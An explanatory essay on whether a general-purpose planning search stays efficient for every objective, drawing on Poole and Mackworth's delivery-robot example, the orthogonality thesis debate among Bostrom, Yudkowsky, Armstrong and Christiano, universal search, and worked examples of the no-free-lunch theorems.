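# Whether general-purpose search stays efficient for every objective

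## Agents built from a world model, a search and an objective

A planning agent chooses its actions by predicting their outcomes. AI researchers usually describe it as having three parts. The world model predicts the outcome of each action. The objective scores outcomes, and is usually called a "goal" when an outcome can only pass or fail. The search procedure tries out courses of action on the world model, scores their outcomes, and returns the best course of action it has found. In a simple chess program, the rules of the game are the world model, checkmate is the goal, and the search procedure explores lines of play.

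If an agent's objective is separate from its world model and search, a designer could apparently replace the objective and leave the agent as capable as before. Some philosophers and AI safety researchers use this idea to defend the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. How much the idea supports the thesis depends on whether a search that accepts any objective stays efficient for all of them, or whether competence is tied to particular kinds of objective.

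### One robot, four goals

Poole and Mackworth write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* that an agent programmed for one fixed goal would not adapt when its goals changed, which is a practical reason to keep the objective separate. Their running example, from *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, is a delivery robot called Rob that moves around a ring of four places. Clockwise, these are the coffee shop, Sam's office, the laboratory and the mail room. Five facts completely describe any situation: where Rob is, whether Rob has coffee, whether Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether Rob has the mail. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible states.

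Rob has six actions: move clockwise, move anticlockwise, pick up coffee, deliver coffee, pick up mail, and deliver mail. Each has a precondition and an effect. For example, Rob can pick up coffee only at the coffee shop and only when not already holding coffee. Afterwards, Rob has coffee and nothing else has changed. The world model is the full list of these preconditions and effects. The search starts from the current state, looks up which actions are possible and where each one leads, and repeats this from every new state until it reaches one that passes the goal test.

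Suppose Rob starts at the coffee shop with empty hands, Sam wants coffee, and mail is waiting. From this state, four different goals give four different plans.

| Goal | A shortest plan | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sam no longer wants coffee | pick up coffee, clockwise, deliver coffee | 3 |
| The mail has reached Sam's office | anticlockwise, pick up mail, clockwise, clockwise, deliver mail | 5 |
| Both of the above | pick up coffee, anticlockwise, pick up mail, clockwise, clockwise, deliver coffee, deliver mail | 7 |
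| Rob is in the laboratory with the coffee and Sam still wants it | pick up coffee, clockwise, clockwise | 3 |

The rows differ only in the goal test. The plan for the double errand is shorter than the two single plans run in sequence, since delivering the coffee and then going back for the mail would take nine steps. The last goal is pointless, even spiteful, but the search handles it as easily as the first.

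Working planning software keeps the same division. Many planners take problems written in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) explains that users typically write two files, one for the actions shared by a whole family of problems and one for a particular problem's objects, starting state and goal. To change the goal, a user edits the second file. Goals can also cover more than the final state. Poole and Mackworth also list maintenance goals, which must hold at every moment (staying away from the stairs, for example), and resource goals, such as using as little fuel as possible, which replace the pass-or-fail test with a score.

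### Why a search needs heuristics

Rob's problem is small enough for brute force. No state offers more than four actions, so there are at most 4^7 = 16,384 seven-step sequences, and a search that keeps track of visited states has only 64 states to examine. Both numbers grow quickly in larger problems, which is called combinatorial explosion. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so thirty more would turn Rob's 64 into about 69 billion. The number of plans grows even faster. With B actions available at each step, there are B^D plans of D steps, so 10 actions over 20 steps give 10^20 plans. A computer checking a billion plans per second would need more than three thousand years to check them all, and adding one step would raise that to more than thirty thousand.

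The standard remedy is a heuristic, a quick estimate or rule for deciding where to search first. If a heuristic could reliably pick out the two actions worth trying from the ten available at each step, the 10^20 plans would shrink to 2^20, about a million. The growth is still exponential, though, and at sixty steps there would be about 10^18 plans. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, made this point in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976): except in very highly structured problems, selectivity delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. They also argued that, for a system with limited processing resources, intelligence lies in choosing well what to try next, and that the amount of searching a system does is not a measure of its intelligence. Chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches or more for a move, while grandmasters seldom looked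 at more than a hundred.

The best-known method for using a heuristic is A\* (pronounced "A star"), which Poole and Mackworth work through in *Informed (Heuristic) Search*. For every partial path p, A\* computes

f(p) = cost(p) + h(p),

where cost(p) is the cost of the path so far and h(p) is the heuristic's estimate of the cost still to come. It always extends the path with the lowest f. Provided that h never overestimates, and that each step has a cost above some fixed minimum and only a limited number of successors, the first complete path A\* selects is a cheapest one. In the textbook's example the best route costs 11. One of the first steps, to a point C, costs 3, and the heuristic puts the remainder at 9 or more. Any route through C must therefore cost at least 12, and A\* finishes without ever looking beyond C, however large the network on the other side might be.

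A common way to get such an estimate is to solve an easier version of the problem. For example, a route planner can ignore the roads and use the straight-line distance, which is never longer than the actual route. The estimate can still be misleading, because a point close to the destination in a straight line may be a dead end.

Rob's model and search procedure still work when his goal changes, but a heuristic designed for one goal can mislead the search for another. In *Forward Planning*, Poole and Mackworth observe that the space of states and actions is the same whatever the goal, and then offer a heuristic for "a particular goal". When Sam wants coffee and Rob has none, they estimate the remaining cost as the distance to the coffee shop plus three, for picking the coffee up, carrying it to the office and handing it over. This works very well for the coffee goal. If the goal changes to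 the mail and the heuristic stays the same, the initial estimate is 3, while the true remaining cost is 5. When Rob takes the correct first step, to the mail room, the true cost falls to 4 but the estimate rises to 4. A search that relied on this estimate would treat the correct step as a move away from the goal.

### Objectives that a search can read

Where a search could get a new heuristic depends on how much information it has about its objective. Newell and Simon's example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. One way to solve it is to generate numbers and substitute them for X until one fits. The other is to subtract CX and B from both sides and divide by A − C. For 7X + 3 = 2X + 18, this gives 5X = 15 and then X = 3, without trying any wrong values. Both methods have the same test for success, but the second uses the form of the equation, while the first uses only whether each number passes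 the test.

The guesser is doing black-box search, which means it learns about the objective only by trying candidates and seeing their scores. The no-free-lunch theorems, which critics of general-purpose search often cite, are about this kind of search. A "white-box" objective is the opposite extreme, because its full definition is available to the search. Baumgärtner, Simpson and Diehl (2026), in *Gray-Box Optimization using Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty*, study the intermediate case, where the scoring rule is known but the process that turns actions into outcomes is uncertain. An agent that has its full objective but had to learn its world model from experience is in much the same position. Even this partial knowledge helps. In the paper's illustration, the form of the scoring rule guarantees that no score falls below zero, and a simple black-box model of the same objective loses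 that guarantee.

Using a problem's structure can make search much faster. *Local Search on Vertex Coloring for Bipartite Graphs* (2026) concerns colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. When the network is a simple chain of n points, a search step designed around the problem's structure cuts the running time from order n^4 to order n^3. For a thousand points, that is roughly a thousandfold reduction, ignoring constant factors.

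Designers can hide the world model from the search, just as they can hide the objective. In black-box planning, the program knows its goal but can only query a simulator, which returns the next state but not the rules that produced it. Such planners have to use less informed heuristics, according to *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (2020). A typical one counts the goal conditions that are still unmet. But *Planning for Novelty* (2021) describes a planner that had no access to the structure of the actions and still did as well as planners that had it, on problems from the 2014 International Planning Competition.

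A readable definition of an objective does not guarantee an easy search. Poole and Mackworth give the example of public-key encryption in *Problem Solving as Search*. The candidates and the test for a correct answer are both clear, but no computer can find the answer in a realistic time.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which excludes wisdom and moral insight. An artificial agent might therefore be extremely intelligent and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make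 as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses almost the same wording for the thesis, as quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014).

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He called these constraints "weak" in his 2012 paper but dropped the adjective in his 2014 book. The blog essay *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) supports that change, then argues that the exceptions, strictly speaking, defeat the thesis. They do defeat a thesis about every pairing of intelligence and goal, but people worry about high intelligence paired with a strange goal, and a simple system's lack of memory doesn't affect whether that pairing is possible.

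In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that every tractable goal has some possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, and that it faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form with a hypothetical bribe. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and would still remember to eat in the meantime. Under the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well as people who wanted the money. No bribe would help anyone make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, or steer the universe so that a cryptographic hash of its complete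 physical state keeps coming out as zero. The strong form does not cover goals like these, because an agent can be only as tractable as its goal. It also requires only that each goal have at least one suitable design, not that every design suit every goal.

The three-part agent supports the orthogonality thesis because its search takes the objective as an input, which fits Bostrom's premise that a search for "instrumentally optimal plans" can serve any goal. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a rational agent on this model has its utility function (an objective that gives every outcome a number) "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module", so one need only replace that function with another to demonstrate orthogonality. Armstrong's formal example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about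 its surroundings and chooses the actions with the best expected result. Armstrong says that AIXI and its computable relatives work with any utility function. Yudkowsky objects that AIXI's computable variant can pursue only goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would not be easy to make it pursue diamonds out in the world, but holds that other formal designs do leave the choice of utility function free.

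### What the description leaves open

These formal agents need enormous computing power. No computer can run AIXI, and Armstrong grants that even the computable versions would need "incredibly large amounts" of resources. Yudkowsky reports that as of early 2017, the most advanced designs for self-examining agents needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. This computing power is closely connected with the freedom to choose any objective, because an agent that can examine every plan needs no heuristic, so no part of its machinery has to suit the objective. With a realistic amount of computing power, an agent needs a heuristic, and a heuristic can be good for one goal and worse than useless for another, as Rob's coffee estimate showed.

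Armstrong replies by imagining an agent with AIXI's resources and some goal G that tries to design a smaller agent to serve G in the real world. If it can succeed, an efficient agent with goal G is possible. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must say that the designer would fail, and that a whole society of motivated people with a million years to work on the problem would fail too. Yudkowsky likewise asks why algorithms that need so much computing power could be shrunk to a practical size for an agent that protects life but not for one that makes paperclips.

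These replies are strong against the claim that a strange goal must cripple the mind that holds it, but they settle less about efficiency. The imagined designer would produce the best agent for G that its resources allowed, but the thought experiment leaves open how good that agent would be and whether it would be a general search with G slotted in. The agent might instead be built entirely around G, with a world model that tracks only what G requires and heuristics that work only for G. The orthogonality thesis would still hold for G, since a capable agent with that goal would exist. But the argument from swapping objectives would fail, because giving the same machine another goal would mean rebuilding much of what made it capable.

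## What it would mean for search to be efficient for every objective

The argument from swapping objectives has three premises:

1. Model premise: a designer can build a world model without reference to the objective.
2. Input premise: a search can take any objective as input.
3. Cost premise: the cost of the search rises no faster than the objective's own difficulty.

If all three hold, a capable agent can pursue any tractable objective, meaning any objective for which some method finds good plans with a feasible amount of computation.

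Some formal work builds the model premise into its definitions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's surroundings by a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. This description includes no goal or reward, and the paper defines a world model as any close enough approximation to those probabilities. Rob's list of preconditions and effects is a simple case where every probability is 0 or 1. So the idea of a goal-free world model makes sense, but an agent with limited resources might not be able to build or use one.

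*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values, arguing that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This claim is about how evolved minds acquire knowledge, and engineers might build other kinds of minds. Generality still has a real drawback, because a model that covers only what one objective requires can be much smaller than a model that serves them all.

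An argument in Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* supports both the model premise and the input premise. Armstrong imagines an oracle, an AI that accurately predicts the consequences of any decision, connected to a human-level AI with some goal G. The human-level AI asks the oracle about various actions and takes whichever serves G best. Together they would make a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must also think the oracle is impossible. But the argument is little help in estimating how much computation the search would take. If the human-level AI has to propose the plans, it may face 10^20 of them, as in the earlier example of ten actions over twenty steps. If it asks for the best plan instead, the oracle has to do the searching, and the argument gives no reason to think the oracle would search equally well for every G.

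Most challenges to the argument concern the cost premise.

| Challenge | Premise at stake |
|---|---|
| No-free-lunch theorems: averaged over all possible scoring functions, no black-box search that avoids repeats beats another | Cost |
| Objectives that defeat every method, such as Yudkowsky's hash goal | None, because the conclusion covers only tractable objectives |
| Deceptive objectives, whose intermediate scores lead a search away from the best outcome, and objectives with no intermediate scores | Cost |
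| Any speed advantage of specialised solvers over planners that accept any goal | Cost |
| The need for a new heuristic with each new objective | Input, if the search can't run without one; otherwise cost |
| Limits on what a single world model can serve | Model |
| Savings that bounded agents make by learning only what their own goals require | Model and cost |

### Three standards of efficiency

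Whether a search counts as efficient depends on the standard:

- Absolute standard: the search finds good plans in feasible time for every objective.
- Relative standard: pursuing an objective costs nothing beyond the objective's own difficulty.
- Competitive standard: the search performs within a fixed factor of the best specialist, meaning the best method designed for that objective alone.

Yudkowsky's strong orthogonality uses the relative standard, and he uses an imagined bribe to measure an objective's own difficulty. But the people who take the bribe and the agent that needs no bribe could both be poor at the job. Suppose the aliens paid people for correct products of five-digit numbers, and the people had only pen and paper. An equally able agent that loved multiplication would do as well as the people, which meets the relative standard, but a pocket calculator would be far faster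 than either.

Richens and colleagues' definition of a bounded agent is a formal example of the competitive standard. For every goal G in a specified family, the agent must satisfy

P(agent achieves G) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves G),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition measures success only, so a robot could satisfy it after a century of computation.

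When computing time counts, the comparison between search and a specialist depends on what qualifies as a specialist. For any single problem with a good solution, some program already contains that solution and prints it immediately, so no search can match its speed. A fair comparison must either use a specialist for a whole family of problems, such as finding a factor of any given number, or count the computing time needed to find the specialist.

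Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, runs all possible programs in parallel and checks their outputs. As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, a program l bits long gets a 2^−l share of the computing time. The search therefore takes at most 2^l times as long as that program would need to run and have its answer checked. This works for any problem whose answers are quick to check, and the factor stays the same however large the problem is. But for a specialist program of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, the factor is roughly 10^30, so a job that took the specialist a billionth of a second could take Levin search 40 trillion years.

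Hutter's own algorithm reduces the factor to 5. It looks for proofs that a program is correct and finishes within a certain time, and gives most of its effort to the fastest program it has found so far. Its running time on a problem x is at most

5·t(x) + d·s(x) + c,

where t(x) is the proven time limit for the specialist, s(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit, and d and c do not depend on x. Here the large number is c, which more than doubles with every extra bit in the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits it exceeds 10^300 steps. *Universal Search* (2003), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, describes the constants in both methods as "beyond huge". It adds that Hutter's algorithm would miss a good heuristic that nobody could prove correct, while Levin's would eventually find it.

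For a wide class of problems, a single general search already performs within a fixed factor of every specialized search, but it is useless in practice. The competitive standard is therefore informative only if it specifies how large the factor may be.

### Which objectives "every" includes

"Every objective" could mean every conceivable objective, every tractable one, most objectives, or every objective in a named family. Richens and colleagues use a named family of goals that involve reaching certain states, or carrying out a limited number of such steps in order, with alternatives allowed. "Most" is the hardest to interpret because it depends on how one counts objectives. Nearly all mathematically possible scoring functions have no pattern, while the goals people think of usually have a lot.

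Armstrong limits the orthogonality thesis to goals that are feasibly simple and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. A goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent. He allows logically impossible goals, since an agent can try to disprove a basic rule of logic even though it will never succeed. His thesis is therefore about which goals an intelligent agent can have, while the efficiency of search is about how well the agent can achieve them.

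Geraschenko (2016) objects that defenders of orthogonality can change which goals the thesis covers without noticing. If it covers whatever goals powerful agents can have, it is true by definition. If it covers every goal that present knowledge has not ruled out, Geraschenko thinks it is probably false, because a better understanding of intelligence may rule out more. For example, defenders already exclude agents with circular preferences, which prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though the sheer number of possible minds would seem to suggest that such agents could exist too. A reply on Yudkowsky's page points out that the arguments that depend on orthogonality still work without circular preferences. That answers the example, but defenders still have to specify the range of goals before looking at which ones cause trouble.

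### Paperclips and impossible apples

Making many paperclips meets the absolute standard, since people already know how to do it. Making the largest possible number might not, because nobody could be sure of having found the best plan. Yudkowsky's bribe is a good reason to think that paperclips also meet the relative standard. The competitive standard is harder to assess. A specialist rival might consist only of wire-bending machines and the software to run them. A general agent could build the same machines, but it would first have to work out that it should, and it would carry a lot of knowledge it never used. The bribe argument includes no estimate of these overheads.

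The goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd fails the absolute standard, because no amount of computing power can achieve it. It meets the relative standard, because an agent paid to pursue it would do no better than one that wanted to. It also satisfies Richens and colleagues' inequality, even for an agent that does nothing, because the best possible chance of success is zero and any fraction of zero is zero. Impossible goals are therefore not evidence for or against strong orthogonality.

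The apple example is a more useful test if computing time counts. A program that can read the definition of the goal can immediately report that no number is both even and odd. A black-box search, which gets no information except that each attempt failed, could keep adding and removing apples forever.

### What counts as an objective's own difficulty

Yudkowsky's thesis covers only tractable goals, which could make it impossible to refute, because a defender could explain any agent's trouble with a goal by saying the goal was difficult. To prevent this, Yudkowsky counts only the search for external actions as part of a goal's difficulty. For an agent that wants paperclips, this includes working out how to obtain and shape steel, but not how to keep wanting paperclips or how to build a successor that wants them too.

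Suppose an agent devoted to paperclips had to use half its computing power to keep that goal from drifting, while an agent devoted to human welfare had no such problem. If this extra work counted towards the difficulty of the goal, the paperclip agent would still be as tractable as its goal, and strong orthogonality would still hold. Under Yudkowsky's rule, this discovery would refute the thesis, which he wants to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition".

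*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that this kind of extra work exists. An agent that wanted paperclips would have to preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. According to the essay, such agents are possible but would probably lose to rivals without these burdens. Burdens of this kind would count against strong orthogonality, but the essay doesn't estimate how large they would be.

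### Building an agent for any goal and switching goals

In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design from orthogonality at runtime. Orthogonality in design means that for any goal, someone could build an agent that pursues it. Orthogonality at runtime means that a single agent could switch to any goal while operating. Millidge doubts only that runtime orthogonality can be achieved efficiently, since an agent that has learned to act well under one reward may act badly under another.

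Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's theses are claims about design. The three premises, if true, would also establish the runtime version, because the same search would serve every objective. If they are false, orthogonality in design could still be true, because each goal could have its own specialised agent. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Millidge's essay, one commenter made a similar distinction. Another replied that arguments about AI risk often assume instead that a simple AI with a silly goal would keep that goal as it became more intelligent. Such an AI would never need to switch its final goal.

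An agent with a single objective would still need some flexibility at runtime. An agent whose only objective is to make paperclips may have to find steel one day and repair a machine the next, so its search has to handle different subgoals over time. The difference between design and runtime also shrinks if agents are easy to build. A system that could quickly design a good specialist for any goal could serve any goal itself after a short delay.

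### Ninety-five per cent or approaching one

Yudkowsky published his article on orthogonality on the website Arbital, where he gave the thesis a probability of 99%. In a comment there, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2015) asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents included a crude search with vast computing power, or only highly efficient agents. He thought 99% was "clearly crazy" if the agents had to be efficient.

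Yudkowsky proposed counting orthogonality as true if a paperclip maximiser could be "95% as cognitively efficient" as any other agent with the same resources, and about equally advanced in technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter test, in which the efficiency ratio approaches 1 as agents become more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in orthogonality was far too high even if the test required only 50% efficiency, though he would then have called orthogonality at least "very likely". If orthogonality did fail, he expected it to fail for human values sooner than for paperclips, for instance because systems that simply sought to expand their influence had an advantage.

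Yudkowsky then asked how much a 5% handicap would matter to an agent pursuing human values. Christiano called it "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic". In his simple model, two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. By the same calculation, a project that is half as efficient wins about 24% of the time. An agent with a strange goal could therefore fail both tests and still be a serious competitor.

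Small handicaps matter more in a long contest, as Christiano noted, because luck tends to average out. If the result depended on average performance over a hundred independent rounds, the project with the 5% handicap would win only about 30% of the time.

Christiano also preferred the stricter test because people can easily persuade themselves that a method is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%, and at 0.0001% a project in his model has practically no chance of winning. Universal search shows how large a "fixed factor" can be. A ratio that approaches 1 rules out such a large factor, at least for sufficiently advanced agents. Christiano thought the only robust argument for orthogonality was that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, which he said "doesn't speak to efficiency".

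## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems are the first challenge to the premise that general-purpose search stays efficient for every objective. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the best-known version, which averages over all possible scoring functions, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Later work established exactly which smaller sets of functions give the same result.

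### The setting

The theorem concerns a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible scores. A scoring function f gives each candidate one score. If |X| is the number of candidates and |Y| the number of possible scores, there are |Y|^|X| scoring functions. Wolpert and Macready point out that X and Y are finite in every search on a digital computer, because computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits.

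In this setting, a black-box search can use any rule, including a random one, to choose its next candidate based on the scores so far, but it never tries the same candidate twice. Many real programs do return to old candidates, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct trials. This count leaves out repeated trials, which can be numerous. If one of four candidates is the best, picking at random with repeats takes four trials on average to find it, while any search without repeats needs fewer.

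The theorem covers only performance measures that can be calculated from the sequence of m scores a search has seen after m trials, such as the highest score so far or the number of trials before the first top score. Running time cannot be calculated from these scores, so the theorem does not cover the computation a search uses to choose its next candidate. It also excludes methods such as branch and bound, which evaluate partial solutions to rule out whole groups of candidates without trying them.

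### The original theorem

Take any search a, any number of trials m, and any sequence of scores y₁, …, yₘ. The theorem amounts to a count:

number of functions on which a sees y₁, …, yₘ = |Y|^(|X|−m).

The right-hand side does not depend on a, so if every scoring function is equally likely, all searches have the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. They therefore have the same average on any measure calculated from those scores.

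The proof works because, under this uniform average, past scores carry no information about untried candidates. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a short counting version for machine learning that also applies to search. With n candidates and k possible scores, k^(n−m) functions fit any m observations. At any untried candidate, each of the k scores occurs in k^(n−m−1) of those functions. So whichever candidate the search tries next, all scores are equally common. Applying this step m times, starting from the first trial, gives the theorem.

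Culberson, in *On the Futility of Blind Search*, reaches the same result by imagining a black box that starts without a scoring function. Each time a search tries a new candidate, the box draws a random score and stores it. Once the search has tried every candidate, the stored scores form a complete scoring function, and every possible function was equally likely to result. The search had no influence on the scores, because the box would have drawn them the same way whichever candidates the search tried.

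Culberson also uses this argument to show that if there are N candidates and no two have the same score, any search finds the best one within t trials on only t/N of the functions. With a billion candidates and a million trials, that is one function in a thousand.

Averaged uniformly over all possible functions, a search that moves towards higher scores is no better at finding a high score than one that moves towards lower scores, and neither is better than choosing at random. If a search beats random choice on one group of functions, it must do worse, on average, over all the others.

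### Four candidates and two scores

Suppose there are four candidates, A, B, C and D, and each scores 0 or 1, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible scoring functions. A search could try the candidates in one of 24 fixed orders, or it could choose each next candidate based on the scores so far. Counting both kinds, there are 576 non-random searches, and all of them have the same average performance over the 16 functions.

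The searches also tie on some smaller sets of functions. For example, four functions give a score of 1 to exactly one candidate and 0 to the others. A search in the order A, B, C, D finds the 1 on its first, second, third or fourth trial, depending on the function, so it takes an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 trials. Every other order gives the same four numbers in a different arrangement. Choosing candidates based on earlier scores cannot help, because every trial before the successful one gives a 0.

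Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, give the general formula. Averaged over all the functions in which n candidates are best, the number of trials needed to find one of them is

(|X| + 1)/(n + 1).

With four candidates and one best, this is 5/2 = 2.5, as before. The formula comes from lining up the candidates in the order the search tries them. The n best candidates divide the remaining |X| − n into n + 1 gaps, each with an average length of (|X| − n)/(n + 1). The search tries every candidate in the first gap and then reaches one of the best on the next trial, so adding 1 to the average gap length gives the formula.

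| Candidates scoring 1 | Number of functions | Average trials to find a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | There is none to find |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

By the same formula, if one of a million candidates is best, every search needs about 500,000 trials on average to find it. If a thousand candidates tie for best, every search needs about 999 trials on average to find one of them.

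Two searches can have equal averages even when one beats the other on most functions. For example, on the four functions with a single 1, the order A, B, C, D is one trial faster than the order D, A, B, C when the 1 is at A, B or C, and three trials slower when it is at D. Both orders average 2.5 trials. Wolpert and Macready's theorem allows such "head-to-head" differences, and they report that little is known about how common they are.

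### Closure under permutation

The tie occurs because the set of four functions with a single 1 is closed under permutation. This means that if you take any function in the set and shuffle which candidate gets which score, the result is also in the set. Adding the function that scores every candidate 0 keeps the set closed, because shuffling four zeros changes nothing. Adding just one function with two 1s does not keep it closed, because shuffling its scores can produce the other five functions with two 1s, which are missing from the set.

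The sharpened no-free-lunch theorem, which Igel and Toussaint credit to Schumacher, Vose and Whitley, applies to any set of equally likely functions. All searches perform equally on every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

*Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains why closure is enough. Even if the number of untried candidates with each score is known, every arrangement of those scores among them is still equally likely, so there is no basis for preferring one candidate to another.

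Without closure, some searches can do better than others. If the 1 must be at A or B and is equally likely to be at either, the order A, B, C, D needs 1.5 trials on average and the order D, C, B, A needs 3.5. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, tested all 24 fixed orders on the 16 functions of the four-candidate example. The results matched the theorem when every function counted equally. Sroka then made new sets of test functions by adding and subtracting the original ones, and on these sets some orders consistently outperformed others.

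Even so, a set that is not closed guarantees a difference only on some measure of performance, which may not be the one a user cares about. Suppose there are two candidates, A and B. One function scores them 0 and 1, and the other scores them 2 and 0. The set is not closed, because it lacks the versions with these scores swapped. But whether a search starts with A or B, it needs 1.5 trials on average to find the better candidate. The average first score does differ, at 1 for a search that starts with A and 0.5 for one that starts with B.

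Closure can also fail when a search repeats candidates. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) treats such a search as one over a larger set of candidates. The larger set has more shuffles but no more scoring functions, so the functions are no longer closed under shuffling.

### Functions with unequal probabilities

The sharpened theorem assumes that every function in the set is equally likely. Igel and Toussaint removed this assumption by giving every function f its own probability p(f). They proved that all searches perform equally on every measure if and only if

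p(f) = p(g) whenever g is a shuffled version of f.

In the four-candidate example, all four functions with a single 1 must have the same probability, and so must all six functions with two 1s, but the two probabilities can differ. If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of scoring 1, any particular function with one 1 is much more likely than any particular function with two. All searches still tie because functions with the same number of 1s are equally likely.

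Now suppose that exactly one candidate scores 1, and that it is A with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. A search that starts with A needs 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 4) = 1.6 trials on average, while one that tries A last needs 3.4.

To prove that the condition is necessary, Igel and Toussaint suppose that g is a shuffled version of f but has a different probability. One search tries the candidates in a fixed order. The other uses a shuffled order, chosen so that its scores on g are the same as the first search's scores on f. The performance measure is 1 for that complete sequence of scores and 0 for any other. The first search averages p(f) and the second averages p(g), so their average performance differs.

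### How rare the condition is

Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the sets that are closed under permutation. Two functions are shuffled versions of each other exactly when they give each score to the same number of candidates. This sorts the functions into separate groups, and a closed set must contain either all of a group or none of it. The number of groups is the binomial coefficient

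C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|).

With four candidates and two scores, this is C(5, 4) = 5, and the five groups are the rows of the table above. Each non-empty closed set is made up of one or more of these groups, so there are 2^5 − 1 = 31 such sets. The 16 functions form 2^16 − 1 = 65,535 non-empty sets, so about one in 2,100 is closed. With eight candidates, 511 of the 2^256 − 1 non-empty sets are closed, a fraction of about 4 × 10^−75.

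The condition for unequal probabilities is even harder to meet by chance. In the four-candidate example, it requires 11 exact equalities among the 16 probabilities. Igel and Toussaint note that a randomly chosen probability distribution satisfies the condition with probability zero.

These counts treat every set of functions, or every distribution, as equally likely. Real problems don't arise that way, and Igel and Toussaint ask whether the rare closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice. To answer this, they look at properties that real problems tend to have.

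### Limits on steepness and local optima

In most practical problems, some candidates are neighbours, such as two delivery routes that differ only in the order of two stops. Shuffling the scores ignores which candidates are neighbours, so a rule about how neighbours' scores relate will usually exclude some shuffled versions of the functions it allows.

One such rule limits steepness, the difference between the scores of neighbours. Suppose four candidates stand in a row, the possible scores are 0 to 3, and neighbours' scores can differ by at most 1. The rule allows the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 but not the shuffled version 0, 3, 1, 2, so the set of allowed functions is not closed. A search can take advantage of this. For example, if the candidate at the left end scores 0 and some candidate scores 3, the 3 must be at the right end. Igel and Toussaint prove that the set is not closed whenever the limit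 on steepness is smaller than the largest difference between any two scores of a function in the set, because some shuffle would put those two scores side by side.

A limit on the number of local optima can have the same effect. A local optimum is a candidate that scores better than all its neighbours. Suppose A, B, C and D are the corners of a square, in that order, and corners joined by a side are neighbours. Of the six functions with two 1s, four have their 1s on neighbouring corners, so neither 1 beats all its neighbours. The other two have their 1s on opposite corners, so each has two local optima. Allowing at most one local optimum removes these two and leaves the other four. The table shows how many trials two search orders need to find a 1.

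| Candidates scoring 1 | Order A, B, C, D | Order A, C, B, D |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 |
| C and D | 3 | 2 |
| D and A | 1 | 1 |
| *Average of these four* | *1.75* | *1.5* |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and D | 2 | 3 |
| *Average of all six* | *1.67* | *1.67* |

Under the rule, if A scores 0 then C must score 1, so the search should try the opposite corner next. That order is faster on the four allowed functions and slower on the two excluded ones, and the gain and loss cancel exactly over all six.

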